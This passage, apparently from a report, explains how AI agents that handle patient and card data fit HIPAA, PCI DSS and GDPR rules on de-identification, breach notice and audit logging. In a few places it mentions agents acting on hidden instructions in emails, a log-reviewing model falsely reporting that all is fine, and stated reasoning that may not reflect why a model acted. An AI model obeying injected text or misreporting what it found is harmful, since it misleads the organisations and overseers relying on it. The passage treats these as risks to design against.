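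The test assumed that the attacker had a database of all the hospital's patients, which few outsiders would have. Some of the clues may also have been identifiers that Philter missed. But the model could guess the patient's borough slightly better than chance from a diagnosis alone, so removing every identifier would not have eliminated the risk.

Language models are much better at identifying people who have written a lot about themselves. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) matched pseudonymous online profiles to the people behind them or to their other accounts. At best, the method found 68% of the matches at 90% precision, while the best method without a language model found almost none. A single appointment letter contains far less information than such a profile, but an agent's memory of "Patient 1" over many conversations would be closer to one.

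### One miss under HIPAA

Safe Harbor has no allowance for errors, so a patient's letter that still contains one listed identifier does not meet the standard, even if the software cleaned the other 1,999 letters perfectly. Local abbreviations can count too, because the last item on the checklist is any other unique identifying characteristic or code. Palacios and colleagues point out that HHS's guidance warns that software may miss acronyms known to only a few employees.

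The consequences of a missed identifier depend on who receives it. If the model provider has signed a BAA, the hospital may send it PHI, so a missed name is not in itself a breach, although the minimum necessary rule still applies. If the translation service has no BAA because the hospital expected to send it only de-identified text, sending it the same name is an unauthorised disclosure.

Clues like those Jiang and colleagues used matter less under Safe Harbor, because general knowledge of such research does not count as actual knowledge that someone could identify the patient.

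Expert Determination can allow for some misses, because the expert only has to find that the risk is very small. The 2018 paper *A survey of automatic de-identification of longitudinal clinical narratives* explains that the level of de-identification required depends on the context and the risk. An expert could consider how often the detector misses each type of identifier, who receives the text and what else the recipient knows. For example, the expert might accept a missed appointment date but not a missed surname.

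Realistic substitutes can reduce the risk further. If the software replaces "Maria Lopez" with another plausible name instead of "Patient 1", a reader cannot easily tell whether any name in the text is real, so a missed name is harder to notice. This helps an expert justify a small error rate, but it does not help under Safe Harbor because the real name is still in the text. Realistic substitutes also create a new risk that an agent could send an invented name to an insurer.

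### One stray card number under PCI DSS

Even one full card number (PAN) brings a system into the scope of PCI DSS. Suppose the Madrid shop replaces card numbers with tokens in the text of dispute notices but overlooks one in a scanned attachment. That number may then reach the model provider, the agent's memory and several logs, all of which the shop had treated as out of scope.

Requirement 12.10.7, which became mandatory on 31 March 2025, covers this situation. A merchant must have procedures ready for when someone finds a stored PAN where it should not be. The shop has to:

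- decide whether to retrieve the number, delete it securely or move it into its protected card systems;
- check whether sensitive authentication data, such as the security code, is stored with it;
- find out where the number came from and how it got there;
- fix the fault that let it through.

The requirement is to plan for stray card numbers, and it does not treat their presence as proof that the merchant has failed. The problem also predates AI agents, as PCI Security Standards Council's *All FAQs* lists an answer from October 2012 on card data that a merchant accidentally receives through an unintended channel.

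If the shop deletes every copy and fixes the fault, it can reasonably argue that the agent's systems are out of scope again. That argument weakens if the same thing happens every week. The shop can delete its own logs but depends on the model provider to delete the provider's copies, so it should find out in advance whether the provider can delete them.

### One missed name under the GDPR

A missed identifier often changes less under the GDPR, because text with placeholders is usually still personal data. If the shop's software misses a customer's name and the model provider is a processor under contract, the GDPR would have applied to the provider's handling of the text even without the name. The miss still weakens one of the shop's safeguards, and the shop may have sent more data than the task needed.

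A missed identifier matters more when the organisation has treated the text as anonymous. The legal test is whether anyone is reasonably likely to identify the person, given the cost, time and technology available. A full name will usually meet this test. Whether a hospital's name or a rare job meets it depends on the rest of the text and what the recipient can look up. Because the test includes available technology, text that was once anonymous can become personal data as language models improve.

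One miss can also expose more than one message. Many tools use the same placeholder for a person throughout a conversation so the model can follow who is who. If the software leaves a customer's name next to "Customer 1" even once, the provider can connect the name to everything else about Customer 1.

### When an organisation has to report a miss

The risk assessment that can overturn HIPAA's presumption of a breach must consider at least four factors:

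1. the nature and extent of the PHI, including the types of identifier and the likelihood that someone could identify the patient;
2. who used the PHI or received it;
3. whether anyone actually acquired or viewed it;
4. how far the hospital has reduced the risk.

Suppose the software misses the patient's name in a letter about her MRI and sends it to the translation company without a BAA. The first factor counts against the hospital, because the letter connects a named person with a medical scan. The second depends on whether the company has other duties of confidentiality. For the third, the company's records may show that its software processed the letter without any employee opening it. For the fourth, the hospital can ask for written confirmation that the company has deleted every copy. If the last three factors favor the hospital, it might be able to show a low probability of compromise.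 This would be much easier to show if the software had missed only the date of the scan.

The hospital can also skip the assessment and notify the patient. HIPAA makes an exception to the notification requirement if the hospital believes in good faith that the recipient could not reasonably have kept the information. A service that demonstrably stores nothing might qualify, although the exception was written before language models existed.

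The GDPR defines a breach more narrowly in one respect, requiring a breach of security that leads to unauthorised disclosure, loss or alteration of personal data. A missed name that reaches the shop's own processor would not normally qualify, but sending a customer's name and dispute to an outside search company in a query could. If it does, the shop must consider the risk to the customer.

| | HIPAA | GDPR |
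|---|---|---|
| No notice needed if | The hospital shows a low probability of compromise | The breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk |
| Notice to the regulator | Within 60 days of discovery for 500 people or more; for fewer, within 60 days of the end of the calendar year | Without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| Notice to the people affected | Without unreasonable delay and within 60 days of discovery | Without undue delay, if the risk to them is high |
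| Contractor's notice to its customer | Without unreasonable delay and within 60 days of discovery | Without undue delay |

A faulty filter can quickly expose enough patients to reach the larger HIPAA threshold. If 155 letters a day leak to a company without a BAA and each concerns a different patient, the total passes 500 patients on the fourth day. The 60 days, like the 30-day period for correcting a violation, start when the hospital discovers the problem or should have discovered it.

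The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of 2025 would extend the 72-hour deadline to 96 hours and require notice to the regulator only for high-risk breaches. The current deadline applies until a new law replaces it. PCI DSS sets no deadline for reporting a compromise, but a merchant's response plan must include notifying its bank and the card networks, whose rules can require immediate notice.

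### When the filter removes too much

A detector with high recall often also removes useful text. In Burkin's test, Philter deleted 7.8% of the ordinary text in the nursing notes, while his own full tool deleted 0.6%. Palacios and colleagues tested a general-purpose entity recogniser combined with patterns. It raised 7,832 false alarms in 100 notes, partly because it labelled medicines, diagnoses and body parts as names or places.

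Such mistakes can change a note's medical meaning. A doctor may record the strength of a patient's leg as "4/5", which looks like a date. If the filter removes it, the insurer may not see the weakness that justified the scan. A filter that treats "Parkinson" as a surname removes a diagnosis. If the filter masks an insulin dose, an agent drafting the patient's instructions could leave the dose blank or make up a plausible number. *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (2025), a review of de-identification with language models, warns that errors may change clinically relevant facts and that evaluations often fail to measure this.

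Replacing identifiers with placeholders is safer here than deleting them. If the software wrongly replaces a date in the MRI instructions, it can put the date back before the patient reads the letter. The mistake still causes problems if the model needs the date for its task, or if a tool receives the placeholder instead of the real date.

In payments, the filter might misclassify a 16-digit order number as a card number and replace it with a placeholder. The processor would then fail to find the transaction. If the agent tried another way, it could refund the wrong order or issue the same refund twice.

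Stantchev argues that a filter should still err toward false alarms, because a blocked payment causes a delay while a leaked name cannot be recovered. This is convincing for the payment descriptions he studied, which are optional. It is less convincing for a dose or an account number, where a false alarm could do more harm than sending the value to a company under contract. The hospital could therefore use stricter settings for text going to a company without a BAA and looser ones for its model provider.

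A false alarm does not itself violate HIPAA, PCI DSS or the GDPR. But the GDPR requires accurate personal data, and HIPAA's Security Rule requires hospitals to protect electronic records from improper alteration. The software should therefore never save the masked version over the original chart.

### What a tested error rate proves

No recall figure makes a filter compliant under any of these rules. Safe Harbor applies to each record, so a record that still contains a name fails even if the filter averages 99% recall. Expert Determination has no numerical threshold. The GDPR's test is how likely someone is to be identified, which recall doesn't measure. A vendor's figure may also not apply to the buyer's documents. Burkin cites an earlier study in which a trained model found 39% of the names in a set of nursing notes, while tools using dictionaries found 97%.

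A tested error rate is still useful, because regulators consider how careful an organisation was as well as whether data leaked. HIPAA's penalties are lower for violations that the hospital could not reasonably have known about than for wilful neglect. European authorities must consider negligence and the organisation's safeguards when they set fines. The GDPR also requires organisations to test their security measures regularly where the risk makes this appropriate. An expert needs to know what a filter misses to credibly certify it for HIPAA.

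These positions are compatible because the test result does not change the legal status of a leaked record, but it can affect the penalty, the expert's opinion and which companies may receive the filtered text.

Burkin recommends measuring recall on a sample of the organisation's own notes. By a common statistical rule, finding no misses among *n* identifiers gives 95% confidence that the true miss rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. To show a miss rate below 0.1%, the hospital would have to check about 3,000 identifiers, or 375 notes with eight in each, and find no misses. It would also need separate results for names, dates and local codes, since a combined score can look good even when recall on names is poor. Running a second detector over the sample would help find identifiers that the human reviewers overlooked.

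Documenting the error rate also creates evidence of what the hospital knew. If its test shows that 155 letters a day still contain identifiers, and it keeps sending them to a translation company without a BAA, it can hardly call the next leak unforeseeable. A BAA would make those disclosures lawful even though the filter would still miss identifiers, as long as the hospital sent only what the translation needed.

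## What the audit log must hold, and what it should leave out

An organisation needs a log of an agent's tool calls because the agent's final answers do not show which records it opened or what it sent. HIPAA, PCI DSS and the GDPR all require some record-keeping, but only PCI DSS lists what each log entry must contain.

| | HIPAA | PCI DSS | GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to record | Activity in systems that contain or use electronic PHI | Seven kinds of event | Whatever the organisation needs to demonstrate compliance |
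| Fields in each entry | None listed | Six | None listed |
| Review | Regularly | Daily for systems that handle card data | Regular testing of security measures, where the risk makes this appropriate |
| Retention | Six years for required documentation; unclear for raw logs | At least 12 months, with the latest three at hand | No longer than the purpose needs |
| What the person can ask for | A list of certain disclosures | Nothing | Their data and who received them |

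### What HIPAA requires

HIPAA's Security Rule covers audit logs in one sentence, which requires hospitals and their business associates to have mechanisms that "record and examine activity in information systems that contain or use" electronic PHI (eCFR, *Security Standards for the Protection of Electronic Protected Health Information*). The program that runs the Ohio hospital's agent is such a system because it holds the patient's chart while the agent works. The hospital can consider its size, its systems, the cost and the risks when deciding how to comply. A short list of times, users and tools might therefore be enough, and the sentence does not require a copy of every prompt.

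The hospital must also regularly review its audit logs, access reports and security incident reports, though the rule sets no interval. It must document each security incident and its outcome. The definition of an incident includes attempted unauthorised disclosure, so a call that the hospital's gate blocks may count as one.

### Whether the six-year rule covers raw logs

Under section 164.316 of the rule, the hospital must keep its written policies and procedures for six years, along with records of any action, activity or assessment that the rule requires it to document. The six years run from the day the hospital created the document or the day it was last in effect, whichever is later.

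This wording can be read in two ways. A cautious compliance officer would argue that the hospital must keep every log entry for six years, because an audit log is a record of activity that the rule requires. The narrower reading depends on the difference between recording and documenting. The rule requires the hospital to "document" security incidents, but requires only that it have mechanisms to "record and examine" system activity. On that reading, the hospital must keep its logging policy, incident records and notes of each review for six years, but can choose how long to keep the raw entries.

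The narrower reading fits the text better, but HHS can begin a penalty case up to six years after a violation, and a hospital that has deleted its log may be unable to show what its agent did. Short entries cost little to store, so keeping them for six years is a sensible precaution. The argument for keeping prompts and tool replies that long is much weaker, because they contain the patient's chart.

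### The list of disclosures a patient can ask for

HIPAA also gives patients a right to an accounting of disclosures, a list of the times the hospital gave their PHI to others in the six years before the request. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Accounting of disclosures of protected health information* (2020), the list need not include disclosures for treatment, payment or health care operations, or disclosures to the patient. HHS's *Right to an Accounting of Disclosures* confirms that the Privacy Rule does not require a hospital to document information it uses or discloses for those three purposes.

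The hospital can leave its request to the insurer off the list because the request is for payment. It can also leave off the referral to the imaging centre, which is for treatment, and the chart it sends to a model provider under a BAA as part of this work.

The exception covers only disclosures that the Privacy Rule permits, so it does not cover the letter that the agent sent to the translation service, which had not signed a BAA. If the patient asks for an accounting, the hospital must include that disclosure. The entry must give the date, the recipient's name, its address if the hospital knows it, a brief description of the PHI, and the purpose.

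HIPAA does not directly require a hospital to log the recipient, purpose and kinds of data for every call its agent makes. The best reason to do so is that the hospital cannot know in advance which calls will turn out to be unlawful. If it records these details only for disclosures it expects to list, it will lack them for the mistakes, which the patient most needs to hear about.

The exceptions could change. In 2009 Congress told HHS to extend the accounting to disclosures that hospitals make through an electronic health record for treatment, payment and operations. HHS proposed a rule in 2011 but did not finalise it. The US Government Accountability Office's December 2026 review, *Department of Health and Human Services*, describes a separate set of Privacy Rule changes that HHS published on 19 November 2026. HHS says these changes are meant to help patients access their records and help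 providers coordinate care. They take effect on 19 January 2027, and hospitals should check their accounting procedures against the new text before then.

### What PCI DSS requires

Requirement 10 of PCI DSS is much more specific. A merchant must log:

- each individual user's access to card data;
- everything that anyone with administrative access does;
- access to the logs themselves;
- failed attempts to gain access;
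- changes to accounts, privileges and login credentials;
- the starting, stopping or pausing of a log;
- the creation or deletion of system-level objects, such as database tables.

Each entry must identify the user, the type of event, the date and time, whether the event succeeded, where it originated, and which data, system or service it affected. The merchant must keep the log for at least 12 months, with the most recent three months immediately available for analysis. It must also protect entries from alteration and limit read access to people who need the log for their work. For systems that handle card data, it must use automated tools to review the logs at least once a day.

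These duties depend on which systems handle the card number. If the Madrid shop's agent receives only tokens and its systems are out of scope, Requirement 10 does not apply to the agent. It still applies to the software that receives the bank's dispute notice and replaces the card number with a token.

The six fields show that an agent looked up a card, but not why. A manager can usually find out a clerk's reason for a lookup by asking. An agent may have made the lookup because of a customer's complaint, a mistake or a hidden instruction in an email, and an entry that meets Requirement 10 in full would be identical in all three cases.

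### What the GDPR requires

The GDPR does not specify how to write a log. Article 5(2) requires the controller to demonstrate that it complies with the data protection principles. Article 32 requires security that suits the risk. Article 30 requires a register of processing activities that lists the purposes, the categories of people and data, the categories of recipients, and any transfers outside the EU. Where possible, the register must also include the planned deletion dates and a description of the security measures.

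The register describes activities in general, so the Madrid shop might have a single entry for "handling payment disputes". That entry would not show that the agent sent one customer's address to a search company on a particular afternoon. The shop needs a log to record such details, and customers' rights are another reason to keep one.

In a 2023 case about Austria's postal service, the Court of Justice of the EU held that a person who asks is entitled to know the actual recipients of his data, unless the controller cannot identify them or the request is clearly unfounded or excessive. In another case that year, a man who had been both a customer and an employee of the Finnish bank Pankki S when his records were viewed asked who had viewed them. The court held that he could learn when and why the bank consulted his data, but not normally which employees had done it. A shop that logs the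 recipient and purpose of each call could answer both kinds of question, while one that logs only the tool's name would have to reconstruct the answers.

The log is subject to the GDPR when it contains personal data. The AEPD calls activity logs "shadow memory" and expects an agent's designers to let people exercise their rights over stored data, including access and erasure. It also warns that logs can lead to excessive surveillance of the employees who use the agent, and that someone might reuse the logged data, for example to adjust a language model.

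### What guidance asks of agents in particular

PCI SSC's AI principles go beyond Requirement 10. An organisation should be able to trace each action to the AI system that performed it and to a human responsible for it. Where possible, the log should also be "sufficient to audit the prompt inputs and reasoning process" behind an output. The shop could then tell whether a complaint or a hidden instruction caused a lookup.

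The AEPD recommends recording the information that every reasoning process handles, the sources the agent consults, and the inputs and outputs of each service it uses. The main aim is to control in detail which data outside services can see, and for what purpose. The AEPD also suggests keeping enough information to repeat a decision, including the intermediate data and the settings that control a model's randomness, so that an investigator could rerun the agent and check whether it does the same thing.

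Practitioners want a shorter log. Revilla, who founded the open-source payment software project jPOS, complains in *PCI DSS and the AI Agent Era* that the standard "has nothing to say about any of this". His baseline is to log every tool call with its time, the tool, the parameters with sensitive values removed, and the outcome. For medical agents, *Accessed, never disclosed* recommends adding the task and the purpose to the access logs that hospitals already keep. If a gate blocks a call and a staff member overrides it, the log should record that too.

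A log of a model's reasoning is weaker evidence of what happened than a record of its tool calls. In the experiment on unneeded lookups, GPT-5.5 returned no reasoning. Two language models sorted 300 samples from the other four models by the agent's stated reason for calling or not calling the identifier tool, and they agreed on only 72%. The researchers caution that stated reasoning does not establish why a model acted. A hospital can still use it as a lead in an investigation.

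### How a complete log becomes a second set of records

Following all this advice literally would create a very large store of patient data. Suppose the Ohio hospital's agent handles 200 prior authorisation requests a day, each requiring six calls to the language model. The agent fetches the chart after the first call, and the program resends it in the next five. With the record system's original reply, a log of everything would contain six copies of each chart, or

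200 × 6 × 365 = 438,000 copies after one year.

Copies of patient data in the audit log are PHI and need the same protection as the originals. A thief who could not get into the hospital's record system might find the log easier to reach. Insiders may also find the copies easier to misuse, because developers who would not normally have access to charts often read logs to fix faults.

The rules for card data are stricter. PCI DSS lets merchants store a card number (PAN) if they make it unreadable, for example by encrypting it. It forbids most merchants from keeping the security code after authorisation, even encrypted, in logs or anywhere else. Suppose a customer emails a shop photographs of both sides of his card to prove it is his. If the shop's agent reads the email and the shop logs the full prompt, the shop has broken the rule by storing the code.

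Good audit logs are hard to alter, because otherwise an intruder or a dishonest employee could erase evidence of what they did. Some storage systems prevent any change until a fixed date. A shop that writes whole prompts to such a system may be unable to remove a card security code without breaking the protection that PCI DSS requires. It therefore has to filter codes out before it writes the entry. Since no filter catches everything, it should also keep free text out of the permanent log.

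The AEPD wants inputs and outputs logged, but it recommends a "no log" policy for a component that serves many different tasks, such as a language model. That component would record only where each request came from and what type it was. The controller can store the prompts and answers in a separate log for each kind of task, under its own rules, so that they do not all collect in one place.

Some model providers let customers limit how much of their content is kept. With the zero data retention option in its API, OpenAI does not save the customer's content to disk, although some features are not eligible. Another option, modified abuse monitoring, stops OpenAI from logging content for review but still lets features store it for the customer. OpenAI's BAA for the API requires one of these two options. In ordinary ChatGPT Enterprise workspaces, OpenAI keeps conversations for as long as the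 contract lasts unless someone deletes them or the customer has set a shorter period.

If the provider keeps nothing, the hospital's own log is the only record of what the model received. OpenAI makes customers responsible for monitoring how their staff use its services. A hospital that turns off retention at the provider without building its own log would therefore have little evidence to examine after a mistake.

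### Keeping the evidence without the data

The hospital can store the record of each tool call separately from its content, which ordinary logs mix together. A permanent event log would hold one entry per call, with the time, the recipient, the categories of data and a reference number for the matching item in a content store. The content store would hold the prompts, arguments and replies for a much shorter time. When the hospital deletes the content, the entry remains as proof that the call took place.

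The event log still has to identify the patient somehow, or the hospital could not find all the calls about her. It could use a random internal number and keep the table that links numbers to patients in its record system. Another way is a keyed hash, a scrambled value that depends on both the patient's number and a secret key:

tag = H(key, record number).

The same patient always gets the same tag, so an investigator with the key can compute the tag and search the log for it. Without the key, the tag reveals nothing useful. An ordinary hash would not be safe, because a thief could hash every possible record number and look for a match, as with truncated card numbers.

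The log is still regulated with either method. A tag derived from a record number does not meet HIPAA's Safe Harbor standard, and the entries are still personal data under the GDPR. But a stolen event log would do much less harm than a stolen set of charts.

The hospital should restrict each store according to its contents:

| Store | What it holds | Who can read it | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
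| Event log | One entry per call, without names or free text | Privacy and security staff | Six years |
| Content store | Prompts, tool arguments and replies, after filtering | Named investigators, with a recorded reason | 90 days, unless an investigation or lawsuit requires longer |
| Hash keys | The secret keys for the patient tags | A system that computes tags on request | As long as the entries they unlock |

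No rule sets the 90 days. The AEPD recommends fixed deletion dates for each category of data but leaves the retention period to the controller. A shorter period reduces what a thief could take, but the hospital has to keep the content long enough for its own reviews to find mistakes. If it reviews the log once a month and deletes content after two weeks, it will often discover a problem after deleting the evidence. Under HIPAA the hospital also has the burden of proving that a disclosure was not a breach. If it had deleted its copy of the letter sent to the translation company, it would have a harder time showing that the letter contained little of importance.

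The Madrid shop could use the same arrangement but keep its event log for less time. PCI DSS requires 12 months of log history where card data are involved, and under the GDPR the shop would need a reason to keep entries much longer, such as the time limit for legal claims.

A developer who attaches a log extract to a support ticket may send PHI to the vendor through a channel the BAA does not allow. OpenAI's HIPAA guide prohibits PHI in support requests, including screenshots.

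An organisation may want to use a language model to review its logs, since an agent can produce more entries than anyone could read. PCI SSC accepts this use, but describes a worst case in which the model keeps reporting that everything is fine when it is not. The model would also be one more recipient of whatever the log contains. Fixed rules can handle part of the review without a model. The AEPD suggests alerts for unauthorised access to personal data, repeated failed attempts to call a tool, and access to specially protected data that the task does not need.

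### A sample entry

Suppose the Ohio hospital's agent submits the request for the MRI through the insurer's portal. The gate removes the patient's home address, which the insurer does not need, and lets the rest through. The event log could record the call like this:

| Field | Sample entry | What calls for it |
|---|---|---|
| Date and time | 3 December 2026, 15:07:22 UTC | PCI DSS; HIPAA's accounting of disclosures |
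| Event and origin | Tool call that discloses data, from agent server 2 | PCI DSS |
| Agent identity | Prior authorisation agent, account PA-02 | PCI DSS; HIPAA's access and audit rules, on a cautious reading |
| Person who started the task | Clerk, staff number 4417 | Good practice |
| Responsible person | Director of patient access | PCI SSC's guidance |
| Purpose | Payment: prior authorisation, task 88213 | HIPAA's accounting; GDPR register, for the activity as a whole |
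| Patient | Keyed tag 7F3A-91C2 | Good practice; the hospital needs some way to find a patient's disclosures |
| Tool | "Submit request", version 3.2, on the insurer's own server | PCI DSS, as the affected service; the version is good practice |
| Recipient | The insurer's legal name and address | HIPAA's accounting; GDPR access requests |
| Data categories | Name, date of birth, member number, procedure code, clinical reason | HIPAA's accounting; GDPR register, for the activity as a whole |
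| Decision | Allowed after removing home address, under gate rule 14 | Good practice |
| Result | Accepted by the insurer | PCI DSS |
| Content | Reference C-550172, delete on 3 March 2027 | AEPD and PCI SSC guidance |

The law requires few of these fields for this call. The call involves no card data, the hospital is not subject to the GDPR, and HIPAA exempts disclosures for payment from its accounting requirement. HIPAA requires the hospital to record system activity but lets it choose the fields. But if the same agent later sends a patient's letter to a company without a BAA, the hospital will need the date, recipient, purpose and data categories. Using one format for every call is simpler than having software predict which calls will need these details.

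The entry lists categories of data but not their values, so an investigator can see that the insurer received a date of birth without learning the date. The task number links the entry to the other calls for the same request, including those to the model provider. Those calls need their own entries because the provider receives the chart.

The log needs separate fields for "decision" and "result" because the gate may allow a call that then fails, for example because the insurer's server is down. The hospital may then not know how much data arrived. If the gate blocks a call, the entry should give the intended recipient and the rule that stopped it. It should not copy the blocked text, since that would put the data the gate kept from the tool into the log.

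### Why shared credentials make a log unreliable

A log identifies the account's owner, who may not be the one who acted. If the agent uses a clerk's login, the record system's log will show that the clerk opened 200 charts in a morning, and the hospital cannot tell which ones she opened herself. If a patient complains about snooping, the clerk may be unable to prove that the agent opened the chart, and a clerk who was snooping could blame the agent.

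Agents that control a user's screen create the same problem because, as the AEPD points out, they can see and do whatever that user can. Revilla thinks the most common setup, an agent on an employee's own computer with that person's keys, open connections and saved logins, is also the most dangerous. He recommends a dedicated machine and a separate account for every service the agent uses.

Sharing one account among several agents is little better, because the log cannot show which agent made a bad tool call and the hospital cannot shut that agent out without stopping the others. PCI SSC wants each AI system to have its own credentials and recommends tying them to that system where possible, so that a thief cannot use them elsewhere.

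PCI DSS permits shared accounts only as an exception, and even then the merchant must be able to trace every action to an individual. HIPAA is less clear about agents. Its Security Rule requires unique user identification, as HHS's commentary in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Security Regulations* explains, but it defines a user as "a person or entity with authorized access". Software is neither, so a hospital could argue that the agent needs no identity of its own.

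That argument would be risky, because the same rule requires the hospital to allow access only to "persons or software programs" that have been granted it, and to examine activity in its systems. The hospital can hardly do either for an agent if none of its logs distinguish the agent from a clerk.

If many people give an agent tasks, the agent's account alone doesn't identify who requested each one. The AEPD notes that an agent may use the organisation's account while keeping an internal record of which user made each request. The insurer's portal would then show only the hospital's account, and the hospital would need the agent's record to identify the clerk. The sample entry therefore has separate fields for the agent, the clerk who started the task and the director responsible for it.

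### Existing log formats

An organisation can base its log on AuditEvent, the log entry defined in FHIR, the main standard for exchanging electronic health records. An AuditEvent records what happened, when, who took part, which record was involved, the outcome and the purpose. In AuditEvent, "agent" means any participant, human or software. One entry can list several agents and mark which of them made the request, so a hospital could record the clerk, the AI agent and the insurer together. The hospital would have to add its own details for the gate's decision and the model version.

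OpenTelemetry, an open-source standard for monitoring software, has conventions for generative AI that set standard names for the agent, the model, the tool and each tool call. Under the conventions published in 2025, which were still in development, software does not record prompts, tool arguments or results unless the developer turns this on. The developer can also store this content elsewhere and record only a reference to it, as in the two-store arrangement.

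OpenTelemetry's conventions help a developer find out why an agent was slow or chose the wrong tool, but they have no standard fields for legal purpose, categories of personal data or the responsible person. Developers often keep only a sample of these records to save money, which is reasonable for measuring speed but useless for an audit that has to account for every disclosure. A hospital could use both formats, writing a complete AuditEvent for each call and putting the same call number in the OpenTelemetry record.

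### The proposed changes to the Security Rule

HHS proposed a stricter Security Rule on 6 January 2025 but has not made it final. Clark Hill's *HIPAA Security Rule Update Delayed Until 2027*, a law firm's summary, calls it the most significant revision in more than a decade. The proposal would require hospitals and business associates to keep a written inventory of their technology and a map of how electronic PHI enters, moves through and leaves their systems, and to update both at least once a year. The proposal would also end the distinction between "required" measures and "addressable" ones, which an organisation may currently replace or omit if it documents a good reason.

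For agents, the map would matter most, because a hospital would have to show the model provider, the translation service and the email company on it as places where PHI leaves its systems. HHS's commentary on the proposal also counts AI software that handles PHI as technology an organisation would have to list. The proposal would replace the single sentence on audit controls with a longer standard that includes real-time monitoring.

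HHS had planned to finish the rule in May 2026. McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026) reports that the government's latest regulatory agenda lists the rule as a "long-term action". Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) cautions that such dates are only projections. Clark Hill's lawyers think HHS may be using the time to reconsider or narrow the proposal.

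The proposed HIPAA security rule was still pending in November 2026, when the EHR Association, which represents makers of electronic health record software, called for changes in *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026). The association objects that the draft requires encryption to follow "prevailing cryptographic standards" without naming any, so organisations would have to guess how to comply. It would accept either a clearer final rule or a new proposal.

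Until HHS acts, the 2003 rule and its later amendments apply, and a hospital has no specific duty to draw the map. It may need the map anyway, because the current rule requires an accurate and thorough analysis of the risks to electronic PHI, and a hospital cannot analyse the risks of sending data to companies it has not identified. An event log that records the recipient of every call would provide much of the information for the map, and would show when an agent had started using a company not on it.
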